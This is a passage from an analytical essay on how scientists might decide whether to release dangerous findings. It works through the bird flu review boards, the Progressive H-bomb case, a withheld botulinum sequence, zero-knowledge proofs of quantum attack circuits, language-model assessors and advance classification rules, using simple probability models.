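The students in these experiments guessed what others thought about things everyone could understand. An insider has to guess what people would think after learning something new, and her own knowledge can mislead her. Informed people have difficulty setting aside what they know when they predict the judgements of people who don't know it, which economists and psychologists call the "curse of knowledge".

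The informed hypothetical vote does not avoid this problem, even though the imagined voters know what the insider knows. They are voting about a world in which hardly anyone else knows it, so the insider has to predict what attackers and hospitals would do without the paper. After two years of working on airborne HIV, she may think the crucial step is obvious and conclude that any competent group would soon find it, so publishing would reveal little. She may also expect voters to find her evidence as clear as she does, when many of them would still be unsure after being briefed on it.

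Measuring informed opinion would be better than imagining it, and political scientists have two ways of trying to measure it. The first is to simulate an informed electorate, as Larry Bartels did for American presidential elections. The researcher uses a survey of how people voted and how much they knew about politics, compares well-informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise alike, and estimates how everyone would have voted if the poorly informed had voted like their well-informed counterparts. The second is James Fishkin's deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again.

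Neither method can be used on a secret. A simulation compares ordinary citizens who already know about the issue with those who do not. Nobody outside the laboratory knows about the virus, and the scientists inside differ from the public in too many other ways to represent it. A deliberative poll has to include the finding in its briefing material. If each participant had a 1% chance of leaking it, as assumed earlier, there would be a 95% chance that at least one person in a sample of 300 would do so.

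Researchers could still run deliberative polls on findings that are already public, such as those in the mousepox and horsepox papers, and ask whether the scientists should have published them. The results would give an insider with a new finding some evidence, separate from her own impression, of how informed people would vote. This evidence would be skewed, because the polls could cover only findings that somebody had chosen to release, and participants would have to ignore what they knew of the aftermath.

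Suppose informed samples approved two in ten such papers, and an insider's first impressions match informed votes 75% of the time. If her impression of the new finding is favourable, the chance that an informed public would approve it is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.20), or 43%, so she should stay silent. She should also stay silent if her impression is unfavourable, so her opinion of the finding cannot change the decision already implied by the past votes. If her impressions matched informed votes 90% of the time, a favourable one would raise the chance of approval to 69%, and she could publish.

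## Telling a few outsiders: what review boards, journals and courts have done

Insiders who cannot predict how outsiders would vote if they were informed can tell a few of them in confidence and ask. Review boards, journals and a court have judged dangerous findings in roughly this way. In each case, people argued afterwards about who had judged the findings and what evidence they had seen.

### Three reviews of the bird flu papers

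In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his group had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. H5N1 has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Lewis and colleagues recount that a second group, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to read both papers before publication.

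Fouchier's talk had already released the idea, so the reviewers could protect only the data and methods. Three closed reviews followed:

| Review | What the reviewers saw | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| NSABB, autumn 2011 | Both original manuscripts | Publish the conclusions without the details (unanimous) |
| World Health Organization, February 2012 | Full and redacted versions, talks by the researchers | Publish in full, after a delay (consensus) |
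| NSABB, March 2012 | Revised manuscripts, talks with the authors, unpublished field data, a classified briefing | Publish Kawaoka's paper (unanimous) and a clarified version of Fouchier's (12 to 6) |

*Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints the official statements. In January 2012 the board's members wrote that they found the potential harm unusually large and that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before. They also wrote that small segments of government, science or society should not settle such questions alone, although their own board was a small group.

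The advice was not binding. Either author could have posted his paper online, but neither did. The journals held the papers back, and flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in related experiments. For several months, people who could have acted alone waited for a collective decision, much as the principle of conformity recommends.

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the papers under tight security. They decided that redaction would not work, because the experiments used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could probably fill in the gaps, and because nobody had a practical way to send the details only to laboratories that needed them. They preferred full publication, but wanted a safety review and a plan for explaining the research to the public first.

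When the NSABB met again in March, its members disagreed about whether Fouchier's revised paper would help someone cause harm. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought it would not do so in the near term, while the minority thought it would do so immediately and directly. The majority expected the results to improve surveillance of the virus. The minority replied that existing surveillance could not detect a fast-spreading strain in time, and that watching for the laboratory mutations might distract people from more important natural ones. The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and both papers appeared that year.

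Some of the majority's reasons could not have come from the two laboratories or from imagined voters. Members had new data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and they worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding public health information and stop cooperating.

How much the 12–6 vote should persuade outsiders is harder to judge, because all 18 members had heard the same presentations, which one member thought were one-sided. If the members had instead judged independently and each been right 75% of the time, the odds that the majority was right would be 3^6 to 1, or 729 to 1, starting from even odds.

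### Who picks the reviewers

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six board members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. In a letter that soon leaked, he complained that officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the two studies, had chosen an agenda and speakers that would produce the result they got. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter for CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own centre publishes, but Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports the same charge for *Nature*. Without alleging a sinister motive, Osterholm objected that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research themselves, and so had a stake in its decision.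 He also wrote that the board had heard from nobody working on surveillance in the field.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, answered it point by point. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her reply that Osterholm had received a draft agenda a week before the meeting and sent no comments. She said officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had covered surveillance, and that the board's own members were impartial experts. In 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012), she denies that NIH had any "right answer" in mind. She also said the board had been judging revised papers and new data. The board's change of position, from unanimous support for withholding to a majority for publication, is therefore poor evidence that anyone pressured its members.

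WHO's meeting attracted a similar complaint. According to CIDRAP News' *Flu News Scan* (2012), the participants included Fouchier and Kawaoka, an NIH official, editors from both journals, the acting chair of the NSABB, and flu specialists and health officials from several countries. One was a specialist in ethics and law. Suk and colleagues note that critics said the consultation lacked a broad range of expertise. Sandman (2012), in *The H5N1 Debate Needs Respectful Dialogue, Not “Education” or One-Sided Advocacy*, called it "one side's caucus" and added that WHO had an interest of its own, because countries in Asia had only recently agreed to share virus samples and might stop if Western laboratories used them for research that stayed secret.

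Sandman also observed that scientists who wanted restrictions mostly believed that ferrets, the animals in the experiments, are a good guide to human flu, and that few mild human cases of H5N1 had gone unnoticed. Their opponents mostly disagreed on both points. The two questions have little to do with each other, so he concluded that people on both sides were choosing facts to suit their positions. If he was right, selecting reviewers for their views on publication also selects for their views on the science.

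An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 40% of all qualified experts would favour releasing a finding, but 70% of those who do similar research would. If officials pick five experts at random from the whole group, a majority of the panel will favour release 32% of the time. If they pick five from the people who do similar research, the figure is 84%. A larger panel widens the gap because it reflects the group it is drawn from more closely. With 21 members, the figures are 17% and 97%. Officials can produce such an effect without misbehaving, just by inviting the people who know most about the subject.

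Osterholm's demand for disinterested experts is hard to meet because the people who best understand how difficult an experiment is tend to be those who perform similar ones. Officials could let supporters and critics of publication each name some of the reviewers, which would at least stop either side from choosing the whole panel.

Even a well-chosen panel has trouble showing the public that it judged well. The NSABB published its vote and the reasons on both sides, but not the evidence from its classified briefing. Osterholm called that briefing incomplete and useless. Patterson replied that many members had found it thorough and helpful but that she was not allowed to discuss the details, so outsiders cannot tell which of them was right.

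### A judge reads the secret

Courts have an established way of hearing both sides, which helps with selection but less with secrecy. In March 1979 the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written it from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. In *United States v. The Progressive*, the government gave Judge Robert Warren its most sensitive evidence under seal, which kept it from the public. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances but could not discuss the sealed material with the editors they represented.

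Warren forbade publication. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war. In the notation used earlier, he thought R, the harm from a wrongful release, was far greater than S, the harm from a wrongful silence. If R is a thousand times S, a judge who wants to minimise expected harm should forbid publication whenever the chance that publication would be wrongful exceeds about one in a thousand. Almost any alarming secret would meet that threshold, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how the judge estimates R. Warren had to estimate it partly from evidence that the editors themselves could not respond to.

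Still, *The Progressive* had advocates with a duty to present its case, which Fouchier's critics lacked in March 2012. Its witnesses included scientists who argued that much of the information in the article was already public. The magazine also exercised its right to appeal.

No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right. In September 1979 a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that set out much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. The injunction had stopped one magazine, but a judge or review board can't restrain someone it doesn't know about who works out the secret independently.

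### A toxin that nobody else could test

The description of the 2013 botulinum paper wrongly said that doctors had no treatment, which undermines the earlier impression that outsiders could judge this case from a description.

The team that withheld the genetic sequence, led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health, had found the toxin in a sample from a sick baby. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011 so it could test treatments, but did not receive it until January 2014. Other specialists also asked, without success. A German researcher said Arnon had told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin, apparently to explain why sharing the sequence would be unsafe. A specialist in Wisconsin complained that nobody could tell whether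 the toxin was new.

The CDC and the University of Wisconsin eventually tested the toxin together. According to CIDRAP News' *Study*, they found that a licensed antitoxin worked after all and that the toxin was a variant of a known type. Susan Maslanka, who led the work, guessed that the Californian team had used an older and perhaps weaker antitoxin. In December 2014, a CDC official said in GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) that he did not think the toxin posed a new threat. Government scientists published the sequence the same month.

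The secrecy had protected a mistaken estimate of the danger from correction. Other laboratories can find an error when researchers publish their data, but not when the error leads the researchers to withhold the data. This weakens the earlier argument for silence, that a group can reconsider it next year, because a group that shares its evidence with nobody may have no reason to change its mind.

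Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, defend the decision to keep the sequence from the public, given what the team believed at the time. That defence does not extend to keeping the strain from the CDC. If the toxin really had resisted treatment, the CDC would have needed the strain to look for a treatment. If it did not, the CDC could have discovered this and ended the alarm. Sharing the strain would have added only a small risk of theft or misuse. The CDC knew the result within a year of receiving the strain, so it might have known before the 2013 paper came out if the team had sent it in 2011.

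The case also shows that outsiders who know only that experts were consulted can easily be wrong about what the experts advised. The journal's editors wrote that Arnon had consulted experts at several federal agencies, and his department told reporters that the agencies had wanted the sequence kept secret. NPR found that the agencies had not recommended this, and the department corrected its statement. Federal officials had supported publishing the discovery and wanted the strain.

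One of the journal's reviewers agreed that the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits of releasing the sequence immediately, but thought the paper had little medical value without it. The reviewer advised the team to wait a year or two and then publish everything. Paul Keim, the former NSABB chair, later argued that the team could have sent the sequence to other researchers in confidence. To stop scientists from using secrecy against competitors, he suggested giving such data to a third party with no interest in the matter, or setting a date by which it must become public.

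### How many readers to trust

More readers would have caught the mistake about the toxin sooner, but each additional reader might leak. The earlier leak figures follow from a general formula. With k readers and an independent chance e for each, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − e)^k.

If 22 people read the material, as at the WHO meeting, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one leaks is 19.8%. To keep that chance below 5%, the organisers would need readers who each have less than about a 1 in 430 chance of leaking.

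Whether a reader is worth this risk depends on how much she improves the decision. Suppose the three insiders from the earlier model hold a majority vote on a finding with V* = −1, and they invite some outsiders to read it and vote too. The outsiders' errors are independent and as large as the insiders', and everyone abides by the result. If m is the chance of a wrong majority, the finding gets out with probability 1 − (1 − m)(1 − e)^k, where k now counts only the outsiders:

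| Outsiders added | Wrong majority | Finding gets out, e = 1% | Finding gets out, e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 8.1% | 1.2% |

If each reader has a 1% risk of leaking the finding, two outsiders are best, and eight are worse than none. If readers are ten times as discreet, eight are best. The table probably overstates the value of large panels, because real reviewers share evidence and their mistakes cancel out less. It also leaves out the benefit of a better decision when the finding is good. Both points matter less than choosing discreet readers.

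Such groups do sometimes leak. Osterholm sent his complaint about the board's handling of secrets only to Patterson, his fellow board members and NIH staff, but the letter reached the press within weeks of the meeting. It disclosed an unpublished result that Fouchier had described behind closed doors, but not the method, so the damage was probably small.

Each reader also becomes an insider who could release the finding on purpose, and in the earlier table a group of twenty insiders who each act alone almost always releases a bad finding. About that many people read the bird flu papers in Geneva. They disagreed with the NSABB's advice, but they waited for a decision and none of them published the details. Insiders can therefore reduce this risk by choosing readers who are used to following group decisions, though such readers may also be more likely to agree with whoever invited them.

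### Sending details to the people who can use them

A panel that can choose only between release and silence will often have no good option. In the bird flu case, the NSABB wanted a third option, which was to give the details to surveillance laboratories but not to the public, and the government said it was working on a way to do this. By the spring of 2012, officials had concluded that they could not build such a system quickly, if at all. The WHO participants had listed unanswered questions, including who would qualify for access, who would decide, and whether anyone could keep the material confidential once laboratories around the world had it.

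American policy also left little room for compromise. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the NSABB for nine years, explain that a 1985 presidential directive let the government either classify basic research or leave researchers free to publish it. Classifying the flu papers made no sense because the scientists had done the work openly. The remaining option was export control, which the Dutch government tried to apply to Fouchier's paper.

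Journals therefore often have to decide by themselves, and they rarely find cause for concern. Rappert reports that the Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008. Editors identified 28 as having potential for misuse and rejected none of them for that reason. The American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. These low numbers could mean that dangerous papers are very rare or that editors do not recognise them. Imperiale and Casadevall think journals are often poorly equipped for the task and wanted a national board to advise them, but there was still none in 2018. Authors can also post a rejected paper on a preprint server.

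Some researchers have since tried tiered access, which lets people see more of the sensitive material if they show who they are and why they need it. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper on how software for designing proteins could help people evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, reportedly holds the most sensitive material and offers it in tiers. Its role resembles that of the neutral third party Keim proposed. This arrangement lets other scientists check the work without making everything public, but whoever controls access has to choose the readers, and can make the same mistakes as someone choosing a review panel.

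To make that choice, Lewis and colleagues propose that insiders disclose a finding in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over people who would misuse it. How widely insiders can share it depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are only a few sophisticated states, they have probably already made any easy discovery, so wide disclosure mainly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, wide disclosure may help them, because even an easy discovery may be one they could not make alone.

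We can apply this to the airborne HIV example, in which publication does 3 units of good and 5 of harm. Suppose that briefing one scientist at each of 20 vaccine laboratories secures 2 of the 3 units of good and does no harm unless somebody leaks, in which case the result is the same as publication. If each scientist has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is 18.2%, and the expected value of the briefing is

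0.818 × 2 + 0.182 × (−2) ≈ 1.27.

That is better than silence (worth 0) and much better than publication (worth −2). Even if further readers added no benefit, the briefing would remain better than silence until there were 69 of them. An insider who considers only whether to publish would correctly decide against it, but would miss most of the available benefit.

The bird flu papers were a harder case because secrecy could also do harm. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as one of the "bad actors" here, since H5N1 might evolve on its own to spread between people. Withholding the mutations would hinder terrorists, but also laboratories watching for the same changes in wild viruses. Those laboratories had the best claim to a confidential briefing, but they were scattered across many countries, so the experts in Geneva doubted that anyone could brief them all and keep the details secret.

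## Judging without seeing the content: proofs, machine assessors and rules set in advance

Outsiders would not need a confidential briefing if they could judge a finding without reading it. Insiders might prove something about the finding, have a machine read it and report a verdict, or follow a rule that outsiders voted on before anyone made the finding.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

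Outsiders who judge a hidden finding need to know that the insiders can't swap it for another one later. A cryptographic commitment assures them of this. The HIV scientists run their file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find a second file with the same string. If the scientists release the file in ten years, anyone can confirm that it is the one they held today by checking that it produces the published string.

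A fingerprint doesn't hide a secret that is easy to guess. If someone commits to the word "yes" or "no", a reader can run both words through the function and see which one matches. People therefore attach a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, and reveal that number along with the file.

A commitment tells outsiders only that the insiders hold some particular file, which could be a shopping list. A zero-knowledge proof can convince them that the file has a stated property while revealing nothing else. Small numbers are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose an insider's secret is the number x = 6. She works out 5^6, divides it by 23 and publishes the remainder, which is 8. This commits her to 6, because no other whole number from 0 to 21 gives that remainder. To prove that she knows the secret, she goes through several rounds with an outsider:

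1. The insider picks a random number r from 0 to 21, say 3, and publishes the remainder of 5^r, which is 10.
2. The outsider tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the insider reveals r, and the outsider checks that 5^3 leaves 10.
4. If it lands tails, the insider reveals r + x, which is 9 (she subtracts 22 from any sum above 21). The outsider checks that 5^9 leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8. Both leave 11.

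A cheat who doesn't know x can prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both, because anyone with both answers could subtract one from the other to get x. He has at best an even chance of passing each round, and less than one chance in a million of passing twenty. The outsider sees only one answer per round, and since r is random, that answer is a random number to her. With numbers this small, she could find x by trying all 22 possibilities, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

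### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Arms inspectors face a physical version of the problem. They want to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but its owner can't let them see how it works. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a zero-knowledge method for this in *Nature* in 2014. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge proofs, explains the idea using photographic film. The owner brings two films in sealed boxes, each already exposed with the negative image of a warhead. The inspectors place one box behind a reference warhead and the other behind the object they are checking, then send radiation through both. If the objects match the negatives, the images cancel out and both films turn a uniform grey.

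An owner with a fake warhead could prepare one film to match the real warhead and the other to match the fake. If the inspectors chose at random which film went with which object, half the time they would put the wrong film behind each and catch him. After ten rounds with fresh films, his chance of escaping detection would be 1 in 1,024. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes equipment for such comparisons.

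The inspectors learn that the two objects are alike, but not that either is a warhead. They need some other reason to trust the reference, such as having picked it themselves from a deployed missile. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype record-keeping system that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, so that states can track warheads and show that they are complying with a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational data. The proofs are about the states' records, so inspectors would still have to check that the records match the weapons.

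### A quantum attack that its discoverers proved but did not publish

In the toy example, recovering x from the published remainder means solving a discrete logarithm problem. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on a harder version that uses elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve it, though nobody has built one. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that such a computer would need fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

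The team, most of whom work at Google, had previously published its circuits, the step-by-step instructions that a quantum computer would follow. This time it withheld them in case attackers used them, but it still wanted people to believe the estimate so that they would replace vulnerable systems in time. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) adds that an unsupported estimate can itself be an attack on a currency whose value depends on public confidence.

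So the team published fingerprints of two circuits and a zero-knowledge proof about each. The proof for the smaller circuit establishes that the team has a circuit that uses at most 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of operation, and correctly adds points on the curve Bitcoin uses in all 9,024 tests. The test inputs are derived from the circuit itself, which makes it hard for the team to choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9024 chance of passing every test, which is less than 1 in 10^39.

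Point addition is only one step of the attack. A full attack repeats it 28 times, with about 0.2 million extra gates each time for looking up stored values, so the total is

28 × (2.7 + 0.2) ≈ 81 million gates,

which is within the 90 million that the team announced. Outsiders have to accept this calculation, and the larger one about physical qubits, on the strength of ordinary published arguments.

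Outsiders also have to trust the software that checks the proof. In *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it produced a false proof that passed Google's original checking code. Google has since fixed the code, and its scientific claims are unaffected. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs shift the need for trust from scientific experts to programmers and cryptographers rather than removing it.

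### What a proof leaves open

Someone who accepts the Google proof still doesn't know whether the team should publish the circuits, because the proof doesn't show how soon anyone will build a suitable computer, how quickly banks and currencies can switch to safer cryptography, or whether others will find the same circuits anyway.

Others did find similar circuits. Schrottenloher published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* in June 2026, with a design that needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He followed the field's earlier practice of making results fully reproducible and left the arguments for secrecy outside the scope of his paper.

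*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which more than a hundred participants and their AI agents competed to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July their best circuit scored less than half of Google's figure, though the contest set a slightly easier task, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Long and colleagues published everything, arguing that the circuits are not a usable attack and that openness helps people assess the risk and switch in time. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both this paper and Google's.

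One group judged publication too dangerous and others went ahead, which resembles the unilateralist's curse. This isn't evidence that publishing was a mistake, since the more hopeful groups may have been right. But a circuit this efficient stayed secret for only a little over two months.

The announcement may have shortened that time. Anyone who believed the proof knew what level of efficiency was achievable, which is the kind of knowledge that makes an idea hazard. Schrottenloher doesn't say that the announcement prompted his work, and he used techniques that were already public, so he might have arrived at the same design without it. The contest more clearly benefited from Google's release. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, a later paper from the Google group, Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) report that the organisers used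 the simulator and tests that Google had released with its proof. Google had released these tools to let outsiders verify its claim, but they also gave outsiders a quick way to test their own circuits. The organisers could check an entry in seconds without trusting whoever sent it, and most participants had no background in quantum computing.

Some entrants learned to exploit the tests by changing an irrelevant part of a circuit until its fingerprint produced an easier set of test inputs. Long and colleagues found that nearly 5% of the scored changes did nothing else. This trick can't get a circuit that fails often through the tests, but it can hide rare failures. Khattar and colleagues now mix a secret number into the fingerprint when they run such contests.

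For the HIV scientists, proof would be both harder and more dangerous. A computer can test a circuit, but no program can establish from a genetic sequence that a virus will spread between people. Even if one could, a zero-knowledge proof would do harm just by revealing that the statement is true, because attackers would learn that airborne HIV is possible, which is what the scientists least want them to believe. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 5% chance that airborne HIV is possible and that, if it is, he would have a 30% chance of making it. Success is worth 100 units to him, and an attempt takes effort he values at 10 units. The expected value of trying is 0.05 × 0.30 × 100 = 1.5, so he doesn't try. A proof that the virus exists would raise this to 30, and he would try.

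### A machine that reads and forgets

Insiders could instead show the finding to an assessor that gives a verdict and then forgets what it read. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* to solve Arrow's problem that buyers can't value information before seeing it. A seller can let a language model read a document for the buyer because the text can be erased from the model's memory if it decides not to buy, whereas a human reviewer can't unlearn what she has read.

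Rahaman and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated market that sold passages from 725 research papers. Language models had a budget and a question to answer, and the researchers compared models that could read passages before buying with models that saw only the titles. For each question, one passage was known to contain a satisfactory answer. When the models could read first, Llama 2 bought only that passage about 18% more often, GPT-4 about 17% more often and GPT-3.5 about 5% more often. Reading first also led to better final answers for the same spending, especially at higher budgets. When models saw only the titles, answer quality stopped improving after about 50 credits of spending.

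The models also had biases unrelated to content. When the researchers offered the same three passages in different orders, Llama 2 favoured the last one and GPT-3.5 tended to avoid the first. Newer models are much more capable, so these results are a poor guide to how well a machine would judge today. But an insider who chose the order or wording of the evidence might still influence the verdict.

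The researchers could also score the models' answers because each market passage has a known right answer. Nobody has a comparable set of dangerous findings with known consequences, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an assessor had judged such findings well.

The forgetting was an assumption of the experiment, in which the market itself controlled the models' memories. In reality, if a company runs the computer, its staff may be able to read the file, which would make consulting the machine a limited disclosure. If the laboratory runs it, the secret stays inside, but outsiders must rely on the laboratory's own account of which model it used, what it asked and how many times it tried before getting the answer it wanted.

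It would help if the scientists committed to the file, the model and the instructions by publishing fingerprints of them before the assessment, and agreed to run it only once. In principle, they could also give a zero-knowledge proof that this model, with these instructions, produced this verdict. In Google's similar proof, a program reads the secret circuit, tests it and reports only the result. But such proofs require a record of every step of the computation, which would take a great deal of computing for a large language model.

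No arrangement of this kind shows whether the file is accurate. An assessor that read the Californian botulinum team's notes would probably have repeated the team's mistake, which only a test of the toxin itself exposed.

Outsiders can still contribute by choosing the assessor's instructions. In the earlier example with 10 units of good and 8 of harm, voters could have the assessor give harm the public's weight of 1.5 instead of the scientists' 1.1. It would then count the harm as 12, more than the good, and recommend against release. The voters' attitude to risk would decide whether the finding is released, even though they never hear about it.

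If all five insiders follow one assessor whose errors are as large as an insider's, the unilateralist's curse is reduced as much as if one arbitrarily chosen insider, such as the tallest, decided for the group. The drawback is that a finding with V* = +1 stays secret 16% of the time. If each insider picks a different assessor and the assessors' errors are independent, the curse is as strong as if each insider decided alone.

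### What the verdict gives away

Even a one-word verdict carries information about the finding. Suppose one in a hundred findings that laboratories submit is dangerous, and the assessor flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged finding is dangerous is

0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15%.

Most flags are false alarms, so outsiders should not trust them too much. But a spy who used them to choose which laboratory to break into would have improved his odds fifteenfold.

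Further questions would make the leak worse. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so outsiders who could question the assessor freely might reconstruct much of what it had read. It would be safer to allow one question, fixed in advance, and give the answer only to the insiders. Laboratories could also routinely submit every paper, so that a submission would not suggest that anything was wrong. Outsiders would then learn nothing about a particular finding, and their only role would be to choose the assessor and its instructions.

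### Voting on kinds of finding before anyone makes them

If outsiders can settle the instructions in advance, they may be able to settle the decision in advance too. Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to consider hazards before starting work, rather than when they are about to publish. Outsiders could vote at that same early stage. There is no secret to leak before anyone has made a finding, so they can debate openly, question experts and decide what insiders should do with each class of finding. An insider who later makes a discovery only has to say which class it belongs to.

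Suppose voters approve the following rule for discoveries about human diseases:

| Class of finding | What insiders must do |
|---|---|
| It could make a disease more dangerous, and doctors cannot treat that disease | Withhold the method, brief laboratories that could develop a treatment, and review the decision every year |
| It could make a disease more dangerous, but doctors can treat that disease | Publish the conclusion now and the method after two years |
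| It could not make a disease more dangerous | Publish everything |

Such a rule treats every finding in a class alike, so it will be wrong about the exceptions. Whether it still improves on lone action depends on how mixed the class is. Let q be the share of findings in a class for which V* = −1, and suppose that V* = +1 for the rest. A rule that withholds the whole class makes a mistake in a share 1 − q of cases. Five insiders who each act alone make one in about 0.578q of cases, nearly all of them wrongful releases. The rule makes fewer mistakes when

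1 − q < 0.578q,

that is, when more than about 63% of the class is harmful. If a wrongful release is ten times as bad as a wrongful silence, the rule does less harm once q exceeds about 15%. A real majority vote among the five would make fewer mistakes than the rule unless about 97% of the class were harmful, so insiders who can hold a ballot have less need of one.

Voters don't know q, and few past cases would help them estimate it. They may therefore misjudge a whole class, and every insider who follows the rule will repeat their mistake. But a bad rule can be changed, unlike a published sequence, and people can criticise it in public without revealing anything.

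Computer security already has rules of this type. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and publishes after users have had time to install a fix. Babbush and colleagues note that the delay is typically a few months but often longer for flaws that are hard to fix. They class the weakness of elliptic-curve cryptography as hard to fix and conclude that they may withhold their circuits. The classification is plausible, but the people who made it also held the secret. Quantum researchers had not agreed to apply the rule to their own field, so Schrottenloher broke no agreement by publishing.

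### A finding that fits no class

The sample rule would have missed the 2001 mousepox paper, which concerned a disease of mice. The danger was that somebody might use the same method on smallpox. Lewis and colleagues point to a similar gap in the American policy in force when they wrote. It covered work only if it was one of seven kinds of experiment and used certain listed organisms, and they thought it easy to imagine hazardous work it would not cover.

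Voters can't list every possible finding in advance, so they also need to set a default for findings they did not foresee. Publishing these by default would give no protection against the most surprising discoveries, which may be the most dangerous. But withholding them could hold back a lot of harmless work, because most new research is unlike anything on the list. A compromise would be to delay publication briefly, perhaps for 90 days, while a review board reads the finding in confidence.

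Voters could also write the rule as questions instead of a list, and some that Lewis and colleagues suggest would work. Insiders could ask how much the finding adds to what is already widely available, and whether it supplies the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project. They could also ask whether it would save an attacker some other scarce resource, such as money or skill, and whether it will become more dangerous as equipment gets cheaper. These questions would have flagged the mousepox finding. But they call for judgment, and insiders who disagree about whether to publish will probably disagree about the answers too.

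### An insider who classifies to suit himself

The sample rule is also easy to bend. Drugs keep most people with HIV alive, but doctors can't cure them. Without lying, a scientist who wants to publish the airborne variant can put it in the second class by saying that HIV is treatable, and a colleague who wants to withhold it can put it in the first by saying that nobody could treat a whole city at once.

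Honest mistakes are enough to bring back the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of five insiders has an independent 10% chance of wrongly placing a finding in a class that allows publication. If one insider's classification is enough to release it, the chance of a wrongful release is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If two insiders must agree on the class, the chance falls to 8%, and if three must agree, to less than 1%. If the insiders know one another, the rule should therefore require several of them to classify a finding together. If they don't, it should define its classes clearly enough that they would all choose the same one.

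A commitment can discourage deliberate abuse. The insiders would publish a fingerprint of the finding and, if naming the class isn't hazardous, the class they chose. When the content comes out, anyone can check whether they classified it fairly. This would deter a scientist who cares about his reputation, though the check would come too late to prevent the damage from a wrongful release. If a computer can test whether a finding belongs to a class, insiders can prove their classification immediately. If cryptographers had voted to withhold any circuit that needed fewer than a certain number of qubits, Google's proof would have shown whether that rule covered its circuits.

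### How these methods differ from an imagined vote

With these methods, outsiders themselves check the proof, choose the assessor's instructions or vote on the rule. An insider's optimism doesn't make their decisions more favourable, whereas it could if she only imagined a vote and had to guess their opinions.

The insiders still choose which property to prove, which file to show the assessor and which class to put the finding in, and they can be wrong or dishonest about each. But these choices are about the finding itself, so a colleague who knows the finding can check them, whereas nobody can check an imagined vote.

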